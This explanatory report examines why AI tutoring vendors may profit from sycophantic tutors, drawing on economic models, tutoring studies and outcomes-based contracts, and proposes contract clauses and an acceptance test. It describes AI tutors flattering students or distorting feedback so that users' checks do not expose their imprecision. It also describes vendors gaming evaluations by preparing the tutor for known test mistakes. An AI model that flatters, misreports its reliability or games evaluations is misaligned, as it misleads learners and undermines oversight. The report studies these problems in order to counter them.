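An exam therefore puts pressure on a vendor mainly through people who haven't bought the course yet, such as younger siblings and classmates. This works only if they hear about the disappointing scores and blame the tutor for them. In Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment, one student who did badly with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own questions.

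### What score guarantees promise

A money-back guarantee makes the vendor directly bear some of the cost of a bad score. Under The Princeton Review's *Better Scores Money Back Guarantee Terms and Conditions*, the test-preparation company refunds tuition, less the cost of materials, if a student's official score is no higher than their starting score. The student must attend every class, take every required practice test on schedule, complete all the homework and sit the exam by a set date. Students in its SAT Essentials course don't qualify if they start at 1400 or above.

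Other companies set similar conditions. Test Innovators' *Higher Score Guarantee Terms* offer a refund only to students who meet "Active Use Requirements". PrepPros' *100-Point SAT Score Improvement Guarantee & Money-Back Guarantee* requires students who already score above 1400 to complete at least 80% of the lessons and eight practice tests, then take the SAT within 60 days.

These conditions are reasonable up to a point, because without them a student could ignore the course and still claim a refund. But they also weaken the company's incentive to teach well. Suppose a course costs $1,000 and 20 of every 100 students meet all the conditions. If the course teaches nothing, luck alone will raise about half of those 20 scores, so the company refunds about ten students, which costs it about $100 per student enrolled. If a good course raises all but three of the 20 scores, refunds cost $30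 per student enrolled. Teaching well therefore saves the company about $70 per student. If all 100 students met the conditions and the same proportions held, it would save about $350 per student.

Even a course that teaches nothing might do better than luck, because scores often rise on a second attempt. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested people on questions written to match the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. An untutored group spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes, watched unrelated videos for the rest of an hour and took a second test. Their scores rose by 7.8 percentage points.

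The starting score can also come from the company's own first practice test. A vendor that made this test harder than the real exam would pay fewer refunds. Nothing in The Princeton Review's terms suggests that it does this, and students can use an earlier official score instead.

Some guarantees require larger gains. The Princeton Review offers one on its ACT 31+ course, which prepares students for a rival entrance exam. When a student starts with a score below 26, the company keeps the full tuition only if the score rises by at least five points. It refunds half for a gain of three or four points and all of it for a smaller gain. Luck is much less likely to produce a gain of five points than a gain of one.

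The Princeton Review also had a guarantee for ordinary schoolwork. Its *Grade A Guarantee Terms and Conditions* promised an A on the next report card to students who had earned at least a B in the preceding course, and a rise of one full letter grade to the others. The guarantee closed to new students on 15 July 2026. The company gives no reason. The promise was much more ambitious than "any improvement", and it depended on how strictly each teacher graded. The company still guarantees exam scores, but it no longer offers new customers even this rough outside check on homework help.

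### Why a company might want its model to agree

Reputation may give vendors another reason to be truthful, because a tutor whose mistakes come to light looks unreliable. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that reputation does not always have this effect. (Xiaoyu Cheng, an economist, is not the Cheng whose experiments on quarrels came up earlier.) In their model, a company wants its AI to look as reliable in the user's field as it is in the fields the company advertises. The company gains nothing from agreement itself.

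An essay mark illustrates the model. A student expects 80 out of 100, while the essay itself suggests 60. The AI combines the two according to its precision, β, which runs from 0 to 1:

honest estimate = expected mark + β × (mark the essay suggests − expected mark)

The honest estimate is 64 if the precision is 0.8 and 70 if it is 0.5, because a less reliable reader should give more weight to what everyone expected beforehand. Suppose the company advertises 0.8 but its model achieves only 0.5 on essays, and the student doesn't know which applies.

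The company chooses in advance how the model will turn honest estimates into answers. Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's expectation than the honest estimate is, and exaggerated if it is further away. Here, 75 would be sycophantic and 66 would be exaggerated. The student may check the answer, which reveals the true mark, and then judges how likely the model is to be as good as advertised.

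The company tries to minimise a loss with three parts:

loss = D(Q‖P) + D₀ · E[α] + E[α · (r − t)²] / (2v)

- D(Q‖P) measures how much the model's usual range of answers, Q, differs from the range, P, that a model as good as advertised would give. This part matters even if nobody checks.
- D₀ · E[α] is the cost of being less precise than advertised. α is the probability that the student checks a given answer, E means the average over all answers, and D₀ is the average cost of one check when the model answers truthfully.
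- The last part is the cost of distortion. Here t is the honest estimate and r the answer given, both measured from the student's expectation, and v is the uncertainty that a model as good as advertised would still have. The further the answer is from the honest estimate, the worse it tends to look when the student checks it.

With β_L as the model's real precision and β_H as the advertised one, the cost of a check is

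D₀ = ½ [ (1 − β_L)/(1 − β_H) − 1 − ln((1 − β_L)/(1 − β_H)) ]

If the company advertises a precision of 0.8 and the model achieves 0.5, the ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so D₀ = ½ (2.5 − 1 − 0.916) ≈ 0.29. An average check lowers the logarithm of the odds that the model is as good as advertised by this amount. A student who had put the chance at 50% would then put it at about 43%. If the company advertised 0.97 and the model achieved only 0.3, D₀ would be about 9.6, and a single check would usually be enough to show that the model is worse than advertised.

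### Checking every answer equally

Cheng and Reshidi prove that truthful reporting is never optimal for the company, however users check. If the student checks all answers at the same rate, the company's best policy is to exaggerate.

This happens because a more reliable model gives answers further from what the student expects. It would mark the essay at 64, so a mark of 70 makes a model look less reliable. A weaker model can look more like the better one by moving its answers slightly further from the student's expectation. A small distortion causes very little loss, because the loss depends on the square of the distortion.

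The best policy multiplies every departure from the student's expectation by the same factor, k, which solves

1/k − (β_L/β_H) · k = a · β_L/(1 − β_H) · (k − 1)

where a is the share of answers the student checks. For the essay, the results are as follows.

| Share of answers checked | Factor k | Mark given (honest estimate 70) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.26 | 67.4 |
| 20% | 1.19 | 68.1 |
| 50% | 1.14 | 68.6 |
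| 100% | 1.09 | 69.1 |

More checking brings the mark closer to the honest estimate, but never all the way to it. The exaggeration goes in both directions. A student who expected 60 and deserved 70 would get between 71 and 73.

### Checking only the surprises

People often check the answers that surprise them and accept the rest. An answer close to what the student expected is safer for the company, because the student is less likely to check it and find out how imprecise the model is. Cheng and Reshidi show that if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, every optimal policy is sycophantic for some answers.

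They also give a condition that guarantees this result. Suppose the student checks a share a of the answers that match their expectations, and the rate rises very steeply to nearly 100% as answers depart from them. The best policy is then sycophantic for some answers whenever

D₀ · (1 − a) > ½ ln(β_H/β_L)

For the essay, the right-hand side is 0.235, so the condition holds if a is below about 19%. For the condition to fail, a student who checks nearly every unexpected mark would also have to check at least a fifth of the expected ones. Even then, sycophancy could still be optimal.

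The other answers may still be exaggerated. In Cheng and Reshidi's example, the company advertises 0.97 but the model achieves 0.3, and the rate of checking rises from zero to a quarter as answers become more surprising. The best policy in this example is sycophantic for about 85% of the model's assessments and exaggerates the most surprising ones.

### A student who never looks up "well done"

Cheng and Reshidi do not discuss tutoring, but many students probably check corrections more than praise. A student who is told "Well done" for x² + 9 closes the laptop, but one who is told that something is missing may look up the rule or ask a friend, perhaps hoping to prove the tutor wrong. A wrong correction is therefore much more likely to embarrass the vendor than wrong praise.

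On this account, a vendor has a reason to make its tutor agree with students even if they don't enjoy being agreed with. Removing thumbs-up ratings from a model's training would not remove this reason. Telling students to check more could make things worse if they mostly do the extra checking on corrections.

A better remedy would be to check praise as often as correction. Each week, a teacher could mark ten of a tutor's replies picked at random, including any "Well done" replies. Exams provide a similar, unplanned check because they test a topic whether the tutor praised or corrected the student's work on it. According to the theory, the tutor would then exaggerate somewhat, but in the essay example this would make its feedback at most three marks less accurate.

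The theory also predicts that sycophancy will vary by subject. It fades when a model is almost as good as advertised, because a check then reveals very little. It also fades when the model knows almost nothing about the subject, because honest answers would all be close to what the student expected, so the company spreads them out to make the model look better informed. The risk is highest for subjects in between, which may well include essay feedback for a company that advertises its model's mathematics.

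These results are theoretical and use no data on real users. Cheng and Reshidi assume that users know the company's policy and draw the correct conclusions from each answer. They also assume that users' expectations are right on average, which is untrue of a class that shares a misconception. Real students reason less carefully, and real companies can't control a model's answers so exactly. But the incentive to avoid being checked doesn't depend on all of these assumptions. It could also arise when companies train models on users' complaints, since people complain about the errors they find.

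### When the answer is only right or wrong

A tutor can vary how bold its feedback is when it gives a mark out of 100, but not when it answers yes or no to "Is this right?" Cheng and Reshidi contrast their model with one by Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in which a news source reports which of two things is true. In that model, a source looks better when it agrees with its audience, even if people don't check surprising reports more often than others.

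Suppose a student's answers are right 80% of the time. A perfect tutor says "right" 80% of the time. A weak tutor that judges three answers in four correctly says "right" only

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%

of the time. It tells the student they are wrong in 35% of cases, compared with 20% for the perfect tutor. A student who can't tell which tutor they have should therefore treat each correction as a sign of the weaker one. If they began at 50%, a correction lowers the chance that they have the perfect tutor to 36%, while agreement raises it to 55%. The weak tutor can look better by keeping some of its corrections to itself.

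Much homework help consists of questions like this, so Gentzkow and Shapiro's model may fit it better than Cheng and Reshidi's. If a student also checks only the corrections, then in both models the vendor has a reason to agree with the student.

### Why more vendors may not help

Competition might seem to solve the problem, because a customer who discovers the flattery can switch. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, explain why it might not. In their model, newspapers can slant the facts, and readers dislike both heavy slant and news that contradicts their beliefs. A reader's satisfaction is

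u − c·s² − h·(n − b)² − P

where u is the basic value of reading the paper, s the slant, n the news as reported, b the reader's belief and P the price. The numbers c and h say how much the reader dislikes slant and contradiction. A newspaper that wants to please this reader moves its report the fraction h/(c + h) of the way from the facts to the belief. If the reader dislikes both equally, it moves halfway.

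Mullainathan and Shleifer find that when all readers share the same belief, two competing newspapers both slant towards it, and competition lowers the price but doesn't reduce the slant. When readers want only accuracy (h = 0), even a monopolist doesn't slant. Customers' preferences therefore matter more than the number of vendors.

When newspaper readers disagree, rival papers slant in opposite directions, so someone who reads both can get a balanced picture. But two flattering tutors would both slant their feedback towards whichever student was asking. A student who took x² + 9 to a second chatbot might hear the same praise again, unless they hid that the answer was theirs.

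An approaching exam may encourage truthful feedback partly by changing what customers want. A student who needs a higher score has more reason to value accuracy than one who wants to finish tonight's worksheet. Vendors competing for that student would have to correct more mistakes, provided the student can tell which vendors do.

### Whether an outside test can tell tutors apart

An independent evaluator could test the tutors and publish the results. StudentBench is one of the largest attempts so far. Northcutt and colleagues studied 2,383 adults in summer 2026, most of them aged 18 to 24. Each took a 27-question test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, then took a second test. Thirteen AI tutors covered mathematics and 13 covered verbal questions, with 12 covering both.

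The AI tutors clearly helped. After adjustment for starting scores, their students gained about six percentage points more than students without tutoring, and about as much on average as students with human tutors. The results are much less useful to a buyer choosing between AI tutors.

| Condition | Gain in percentage points | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Highest AI tutor (Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning) | 16.0 | 13.7 to 18.4 |
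| Human tutors | 14.9 | 12.4 to 17.3 |
| Lowest AI tutor (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 12.1 | 9.7 to 14.5 |
| No tutoring | 7.8 | 5.8 to 9.7 |

The ranges for the highest and lowest AI tutors overlap, and a test across all 12 found no significant differences (p = 0.755). With about 160 sessions per tutor, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two given tutors only if that difference was nearly five points, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest tutors. Detecting a true difference of two points would take about 940 people per tutor.

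Northcutt and colleagues say their work clearly separates the tutors on lesson planning, practice problems, conversational style, cost and engagement, but those measures may be poor guides to learning. Expert tutors thought highly of the lesson plans and practice problems from Anthropic's Opus models, yet the three Opus tutors ranked first, sixth and tenth for learning gains.

The models' running costs, which range from $0.07 to $21.24 per session, are more useful to a buyer. If nobody can show that the expensive models teach more, a vendor has a good case for using a cheap one. But the study did not show that all the tutors teach equally well, and a cheap model could be worse in ways that an hour of exam practice doesn't reveal.

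Sycophancy may be one of those ways. The study's software, not the chatbot, marked most of the practice answers against a key, and after a wrong answer it asked the tutor to help the student find the mistake. A chatbot has many more chances to flatter a student who is alone with it and a worksheet. Participants also earned $50 regardless of their scores, and they took the second test straight away, so the study doesn't show how much they remembered later.

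Northcutt and colleagues also gave all the models the same short instructions and very little extra software, so they tested language models, not the products that schools buy. A vendor's own instructions and answer checks could change the ranking. The company Handshake AI ran and funded the study, and has released the anonymised data and the code so sceptics can repeat the analysis.

### Who should pay the evaluator

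An evaluator has incentives too. In many industries, firms choose and pay the auditors who inspect them, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement in Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting factories had to hire auditors to measure their emissions.

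The old system already had formal safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and risked losing their licence for false reports. But factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors sometimes skipped them. Independent inspectors took the same measurements and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit.

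The experiment covered 473 factories. For a random half, the researchers and the state regulator changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent inspectors repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

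False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about any excess. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

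Companies that certify educational products could face the same conflict if vendors choose and pay them. A purchaser who sees a certificate on a tutor's website should ask who paid for it, and whether the vendor could have hired another certifier after a bad result. Districts could instead pay into a common fund, with evaluators assigned at random. Vendors could contribute too, as long as they had no say in who tested their product.

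The purchaser should also ask what the certifier tested. A certifier can check privacy policies, or whether a study meets one of the ESSA tiers, without ever seeing how the tutor responds to a student who is wrong. The certificate's price can be a clue, as it was in Gujarat. Detecting a two-point difference between two tutors in StudentBench would take about 1,900 people, or $94,000 in payments to participants alone, so a certificate that costs a few thousand dollars can't rest on a new trial of that size.

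Testing for sycophancy is far cheaper. An evaluator could run a few hundred scripted conversations in which a student defends a wrong answer, like those in EduFrameTrap, and have people grade the tutor's replies. The vendor might change the model a month later, so the evaluator would need to repeat the test on the live product, through an ordinary student account and without warning the vendor.

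## Paying for learning and writing correction into contracts

An evaluator's findings change a tutor only if a buyer acts on them. A district can commit to acting on them in its contract, either by basing part of the payment on what students learn or by requiring the tutor to correct mistakes and checking that it does. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory, a garage can stay honest if customers can hold it liable for a failed repair, which is like paying for learning, or if they can verify which repair it did, which is like checking that the tutor corrects mistakes.

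An outcomes-based contract makes part of the vendor's pay depend on agreed student results. Lu, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Contract?*, analysed 123 American contracts for teaching products and services. Fewer than one in five of the ordinary contracts tied payment to results, according to a summary from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative.

### Which payments reward correction

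Duval County, the Florida district around Jacksonville, hired the company FEV Tutor to give struggling eighth-graders three half-hour maths sessions a week. FutureEd's *Outcomes-based Tutoring Contracts Get Results, Save Money* gives the contract's rates.

| Payment per student | Condition | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| $800 | The student receives tutoring | Enrolment |
| $530 | The student hits a midyear growth target | Early progress |
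| $700 | The student then hits an end-of-year growth target | Progress over the whole year |
| $420 | The student also scores proficient on the state test | Reaching the state's standard |

The vendor can earn up to $2,450 per student, and two thirds of that depends on results. Suppose two AI tutors each taught 100 students on these terms. With a flattering tutor, 40 students hit the midyear target, 28 of those hit the second target, and 15 of those reach proficiency. With a correcting tutor, the numbers are 50, 40 and 25. The vendor would earn $47,100 in results payments with the flattering tutor and $65,000 with the correcting tutor, or $179 more per student. Under a flat licence, it would earn nothing extra for correcting.

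FEV Tutor worked with 451 students in its first season, from January to May, and 42% of them achieved at least the expected growth. Duval paid 57% of the potential performance fees and kept the rest, nearly $70,000. The unpaid share would have been about $320,000 on the full schedule, so presumably only some of the payments were available in that shortened season.

Ector County in Texas ties much less of the money to learning. It pays $25 for each completed session, or $27.50 or more if the student makes more than a year's growth. The rate falls to $21.25 if a student who had made gains drops below the 40th percentile. A vendor earns $1,275 from 60 sessions at the lowest rate and $1,265 from 46 sessions at $27.50. Where attendance depends on the student's mood, a vendor could therefore earn as much from a pleasant tutor that teaches badly as from a less pleasant one that teaches well.

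Many contracts also set a minimum amount of use. In the Texas Education Agency's *Example Outcomes Based Contract Terms*, a template for districts, results count only for students who used the product for an agreed number of minutes a day and took the state test in both years. The vendor loses 10% of its price for a student who gains 10 points or fewer and earns a 5% bonus for one who gains at least 21. At the template's example price of $83.33, the loss is $8.33 and the bonus is $4.17. The price doesn't change for a student who falls short of the minimum use, so the vendor loses money if a student keeps using the product and learns little, but not if the student gives up.

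The Southern Education Foundation's *Outcomes Based Contracting for Education Technology* (2024) proposes a clause that protects vendors further. If students don't use the product enough, or teachers don't attend enough training, the district must make the outcome payments for the affected students whatever their results. This is fair to a company that can't control school timetables, and it gives the company less reason to flatter students to keep them coming. However, the district now has to pay even for poor results if students don't use the product enough, so its staff may come to prefer a tutor that students don't resist.

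The foundation's pilot programme grew into the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting, a nonprofit that promotes these contracts. Its *Standards of Excellence for Outcome Based Contracting* recommends tying at least 40% of a software contract's value to student outcomes and tracking a few other measures, such as lesson pass rates and teachers' feedback, without tying payment to them. Keeping pass rates out of the payment terms is sensible, because a tutor can raise its own pass rate by letting mistakes through.

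The "outcome" a contract pays for may not be learning. *Buying Outcomes, Not Services* (Walker, Busbey and colleagues, 2026) describes a staff-training contract between Maynard School District in Arkansas and the company Amplify. Amplify receives $80,000 for the training and up to $20,000 more if school leaders and teachers say in a survey that they feel confident about skills such as using assessment data. A similar clause in a contract for an AI tutor, tied to students' confidence, would reward flattery. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, people who used the unmodified chatbot grew more confident, although very few found the rule.

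### The WestEd evaluation

The Center commissioned the first independent evaluation of these contracts from Krausen, Tanner and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation WestEd. They studied eight districts in California, Florida, Mississippi and Texas that had adopted the contracts early, and hoped to measure the effects of ten tutoring and software programmes.

Their method relied on eligibility cutoffs. If a district offers a programme only to students who scored below 50 on a test, students who scored 49 and 51 are probably very similar, but only those who scored 49 receive it. A gap between the two groups a year later is good evidence that the programme made a difference.

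Only four of the ten programmes allowed this comparison, according to FutureEd's *What Happens When Tutoring and EdTech Vendors’ Pay Depends on Student Results?*. In the others, schools filled empty places with higher-achieving students or failed to get eligible students to attend. One district let first-graders use its reading software unless they had a perfect score on a kindergarten assessment.

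Three of the four programmes produced gains. The fourth, an online tutoring programme meant to run for most of the school year, lasted about two months. *Cultivating a Culture of Continuous Improvement through Outcomes Based Contracting* (Lenthe, Jackson and Gazdick) describes one of the successful three, an AI reading tutor, in more detail. About 2,000 pupils in 22 schools were supposed to use it for 30 minutes a week over 25 weeks. Second-graders assigned to it were 28 percentage points more likely to reach proficiency in the end-of-year English test. Third- and fourth-graders used it about as much but showed no gain.

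A rise of 28 points is surprisingly large. Suppose half of the second-graders near the cutoff would have reached proficiency anyway, and the tutor raised that to 78%. If those children's later scores varied about two thirds as much as the whole grade's, the tutor would have raised their scores by roughly half of the grade's standard deviation. Khan Academy's Tennessee trial found a gain of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, though in a different subject and with older students. The reading tutor may suit younger children better, as the Center believes, but when only one grade out of three shows a gain, luck may have inflated the result. Another district should try the tutor with second-graders before anyone relies on the figure.

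The other two gains came from tutoring programmes. In one district, literacy tutoring made students much more likely to reach the reading target. In another, maths tutoring may have contributed to strong growth (Klein, 2026, *Should Districts Pay Vendors Based on Student Outcomes?*).

These results are much stronger evidence about the programmes than about the contracts. Krausen and colleagues compared students who received a programme with students who didn't. To isolate the contract's effect, they would have needed similar students using the same programme under an ordinary contract. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *Third-party Evaluation Finds Outcomes Based Contracts Can Improve Student Outcomes* (2026) acknowledges that the contract's effect can't be separated from the programme's. Each district also received about $80,000 worth of coaching, which might have improved attendance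 and teaching even without payment for results.

K-12 Dive reports that the districts spent about as much as they did under traditional contracts. Some districts had to cover costs when they failed to do their part, such as getting students to sessions, and some vendors said they lost money. One vendor complained to the researchers that it carried "an outsized share of the risk" because it paid to set up the programme before knowing whether the district would run it properly.

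### More use, but no evidence on tone

The contracts do seem to get students to turn up. Digital Promise's *New Report* (2026) shows that in the first group of districts to buy software this way, 50% to 95% of participating students met the usage requirement, depending on the district. Walker and colleagues compared Arkansas schools inside an outcomes-based programme with schools outside it, most of which had hired the same vendors. Students at schools in the programme received an average of 29 tutoring sessions, compared with 13 at the other schools.

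Neither comparison proves that the payments caused the difference. Districts in these programmes choose a specific group of students and set aside time for them, so usage should be higher than for optional software available to every student.

Usage figures can also vary with the definition. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026) says that 94% of Duval students met the recommended use of an AI reading program. For what appears to be the same program, Lenthe and colleagues report that 73.8% reached at least three quarters of the recommended amount.

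Districts told Digital Promise that they struggled to choose a test to base payments on. They also found it hard to set a fair price for each result, since vendors' prices are often not public. But some districts have withheld money. Fresno, California, for example, paid less than full price for the learning program i-Ready because students missed some of the agreed targets, K-12 Dive reports.

No study seems to have examined what these tutors told students who were wrong, so there is no direct evidence that paying for results makes a tutor less flattering. The only support is the reasoning that correction should help students reach their targets.

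Governments are encouraging the contracts anyway. FutureEd reports that Michigan schools must use them to get money from a $50 million fund for online tutoring. The US Education Department's letter of 20 August 2026 is guidance and does not require them.

### Cheap software leaves little to withhold

By the end of 2025, the Center had counted 46 completed contracts worth $28 million and covering 63,300 students, or about $440 per student. On average, 42% of the value depended on results, and vendors earned 70% of that portion, so districts withheld about 13% of the total.

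An AI tutor can cost far less than this. At Khanmigo's list price of $10 per student, putting 40% at stake means $4 per student, or $40,000 in a district with 10,000 students. Coaching like that in the WestEd study would cost twice as much. The Center is trying versions that cost less than $10,000 per district, which would suit a cheap tutor better.

A vendor might still respond to $4 per student if many districts offered it, because one improvement to the software would earn the payment from all of them. A single district probably can't get a vendor to change a product it sells to hundreds of others.

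### How paying for results can go wrong

Companies have been caught teaching to the test before. In 1969–70, the school district in Texarkana, Arkansas, hired Dorsett Educational Systems to teach students at risk of dropping out, and paid it according to their test gains. Reviewers later found that the company's lessons had included questions from the final tests.

The federal Office of Economic Opportunity tried the idea on a larger scale in 1970–71. Six companies taught reading and maths to low-achieving students in 18 districts, and their pay depended on test gains. Overall, these students gained little or no more than comparison students in ordinary classes. Lu and colleagues, who cite Gramlich and Koshel's 1975 evaluation, are more hopeful about this and later projects. They say the contracts are complex to run but can work with careful monitoring.

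The experiment suggests that paying for a result doesn't teach a company how to produce it. AI vendors may be in a better position than the companies of 1970, because they can change how a tutor responds to every student at once and measure what happens. They can also drill students on likely test questions much more cheaply than those companies could. A contract that pays for algebra scores gives a vendor little reason to correct bad reasoning in history essays, as the theory of multitask incentives predicts.

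Lu and colleagues warn that badly designed payments could lead vendors to serve the students who are easiest to help. For example, a vendor is unlikely to earn Duval's $420 payment for proficiency with a student who is three years behind. An AI vendor could favor easier students without turning anyone away, by using a more expensive model for students close to a target and a cheaper one for the rest. The Center's standards reduce the problem by requiring each contract to cover students with similar past results, but even these students differ in how close they are to the target.

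Luck also affects payments. Suppose 50 students use a flattering tutor and 50 use a correcting one, and each student's chance of reaching the target is 50% with the first and 60% with the second. Almost one time in five, at least as many students would reach the target with the flattering tutor as with the correcting one. With 500 students in each group, this would hardly ever happen.

That is a smaller problem for per-student payments than for renewal decisions. A district deciding whether to renew has to work out which tutor is better, and with small groups it often can't. A vendor paid for each success earns more on average from the better tutor, whether or not anyone can detect the difference. But a small company could go bankrupt after one unlucky year, so it may charge more to cover the risk or refuse to sign.

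Paying for results also helps when the results arrive after renewal. The Texas template advises making the last instalment at least as large as the amount that depends on results, so that the vendor never has to return money. A district could hold that instalment until state test results arrive in summer, even if it renewed the contract in spring.

A district that waits until summer still won't know what students remember a year later. Contracts based on end-of-course scores would have favoured the Air Force Academy professors whose students went on to do worse in advanced courses. A district could hold back part of the payment until a test the following autumn, but vendors who already complain about risk would probably want a higher price.

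### Rules against flattery

A district can also specify how the tutor must behave. The UK Department for Education does this in its product safety standards for generative AI, updated in January 2026. The standards treat flattery as a form of manipulation that products for schools should avoid. Schools can cite the standards when they question a vendor.

A rule against flattery is easiest to apply to gushing praise. A tutor that accepts x² + 9 with a plain "Yes, that's right" could seem to comply, so a rule for tutors should also forbid endorsing wrong work.

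California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, covers dangers such as suicide and sexual content for minors, but it doesn't set a standard for feedback on schoolwork. In December 2025, a large group of US state attorneys general sent AI companies a non-binding letter asking them to test their models for sycophantic and delusional replies.

A district could write its own clause:

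> The tutor shall not describe incorrect work as correct. It shall not withdraw a valid correction unless the student gives a valid reason. It may guide the student with questions first, but shall make clear before the exercise ends that the work contains a mistake.

The last sentence allows for good teaching, since a tutor that asks a student to try x = 1 hasn't yet said that anything is wrong. But the clause would have little effect unless the district checked whether the tutor followed it.

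### An acceptance test

Buyers of custom software often test it before making the final payment. A district could do the same with an AI tutor. Its teachers could collect test cases, such as 40 typical mistakes from their students' work and 20 correct solutions. EduFrameTrap could supply more mistakes and examples of how students argue.

A tester logs in with an ordinary student account and submits each mistake in three separate conversations, which makes 120 conversations. After the tutor replies, the tester pushes back by misapplying a more advanced idea in one conversation, citing the class notes in another and pleading in the third. The tester also submits each correct solution three times and expresses doubt about it, which adds 60 more conversations and prevents a tutor from passing by finding fault with everything.

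Two teachers then mark each conversation without seeing each other's marks. They record whether the tutor noticed the mistake, whether it gave way, and whether it rejected correct work. Suppose a tutor passes the pressure part of the test if it gives way in no more than 10% of the 120 conversations. The table shows how often different tutors would pass, compared with a quick check of 20 conversations. The calculation assumes the conversations are independent, but each mistake appears in three of them, so the real test would be somewhat less precise.

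| How often the tutor really gives way | Chance of passing with 20 conversations | Chance of passing with 120 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 14% | 45% | 13% |
| 20% | 21% | Under 1% |

The middle row matches the rate at which GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in during Kasneci and Kasneci's tests. The quick check would catch a tutor that nearly always gives in, but almost half the time it would pass one that gives in as often as these two models did.

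The full test might take 50 hours: 10 to prepare the material, 15 to hold the conversations, 18 to mark them and 7 to settle disagreements. At $50 an hour, it would cost $2,500. That is 2.5% of the contract for a district that buys 10,000 licences at $10, but half of it for one that buys 500, so small districts would do better to share a test. The tutor is usually the same product everywhere, though the districts would need to check that they all use the same settings.

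### How a vendor could game the test

The easiest way for a vendor to game the test would be to learn the 40 mistakes in advance and add instructions for each one, leaving the tutor otherwise unchanged. Using new mistakes in each test would prevent this. If a vendor then prepared by making its tutor better at catching mistakes in general, it would be doing what the district wanted.

The vendor could also change the model after it passes the test, so the contract should require notice of any change and allow unannounced retests, with part of the fee at stake each time. Testers would need to keep the hours and spelling typical of students, because the software could respond differently to an account that submits 60 tidy algebra problems in one morning.

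Vague replies would be harder to mark. A tutor could answer every objection with "You've made an interesting point, and there are different ways to see this", which neither accepts nor rejects the student's answer. The markers should count this as giving way if a typical student would come away believing the mistake. Markers will sometimes disagree, and the vendor will dispute close cases, so the contract should name someone independent to decide them.

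A tutor could also pass the acceptance test honestly and still teach badly, for example by explaining every correction in terms a fourteen-year-old couldn't follow. Payment for results addresses this weakness, while the acceptance test can catch a flattering tutor months before any exam. On a $10 licence, a district might pay $5 as a base fee, $4 for results and $1 for passing unannounced retests. With 10,000 students, $10,000 of the vendor's annual payment would then depend on whether its tutor stands by its corrections.
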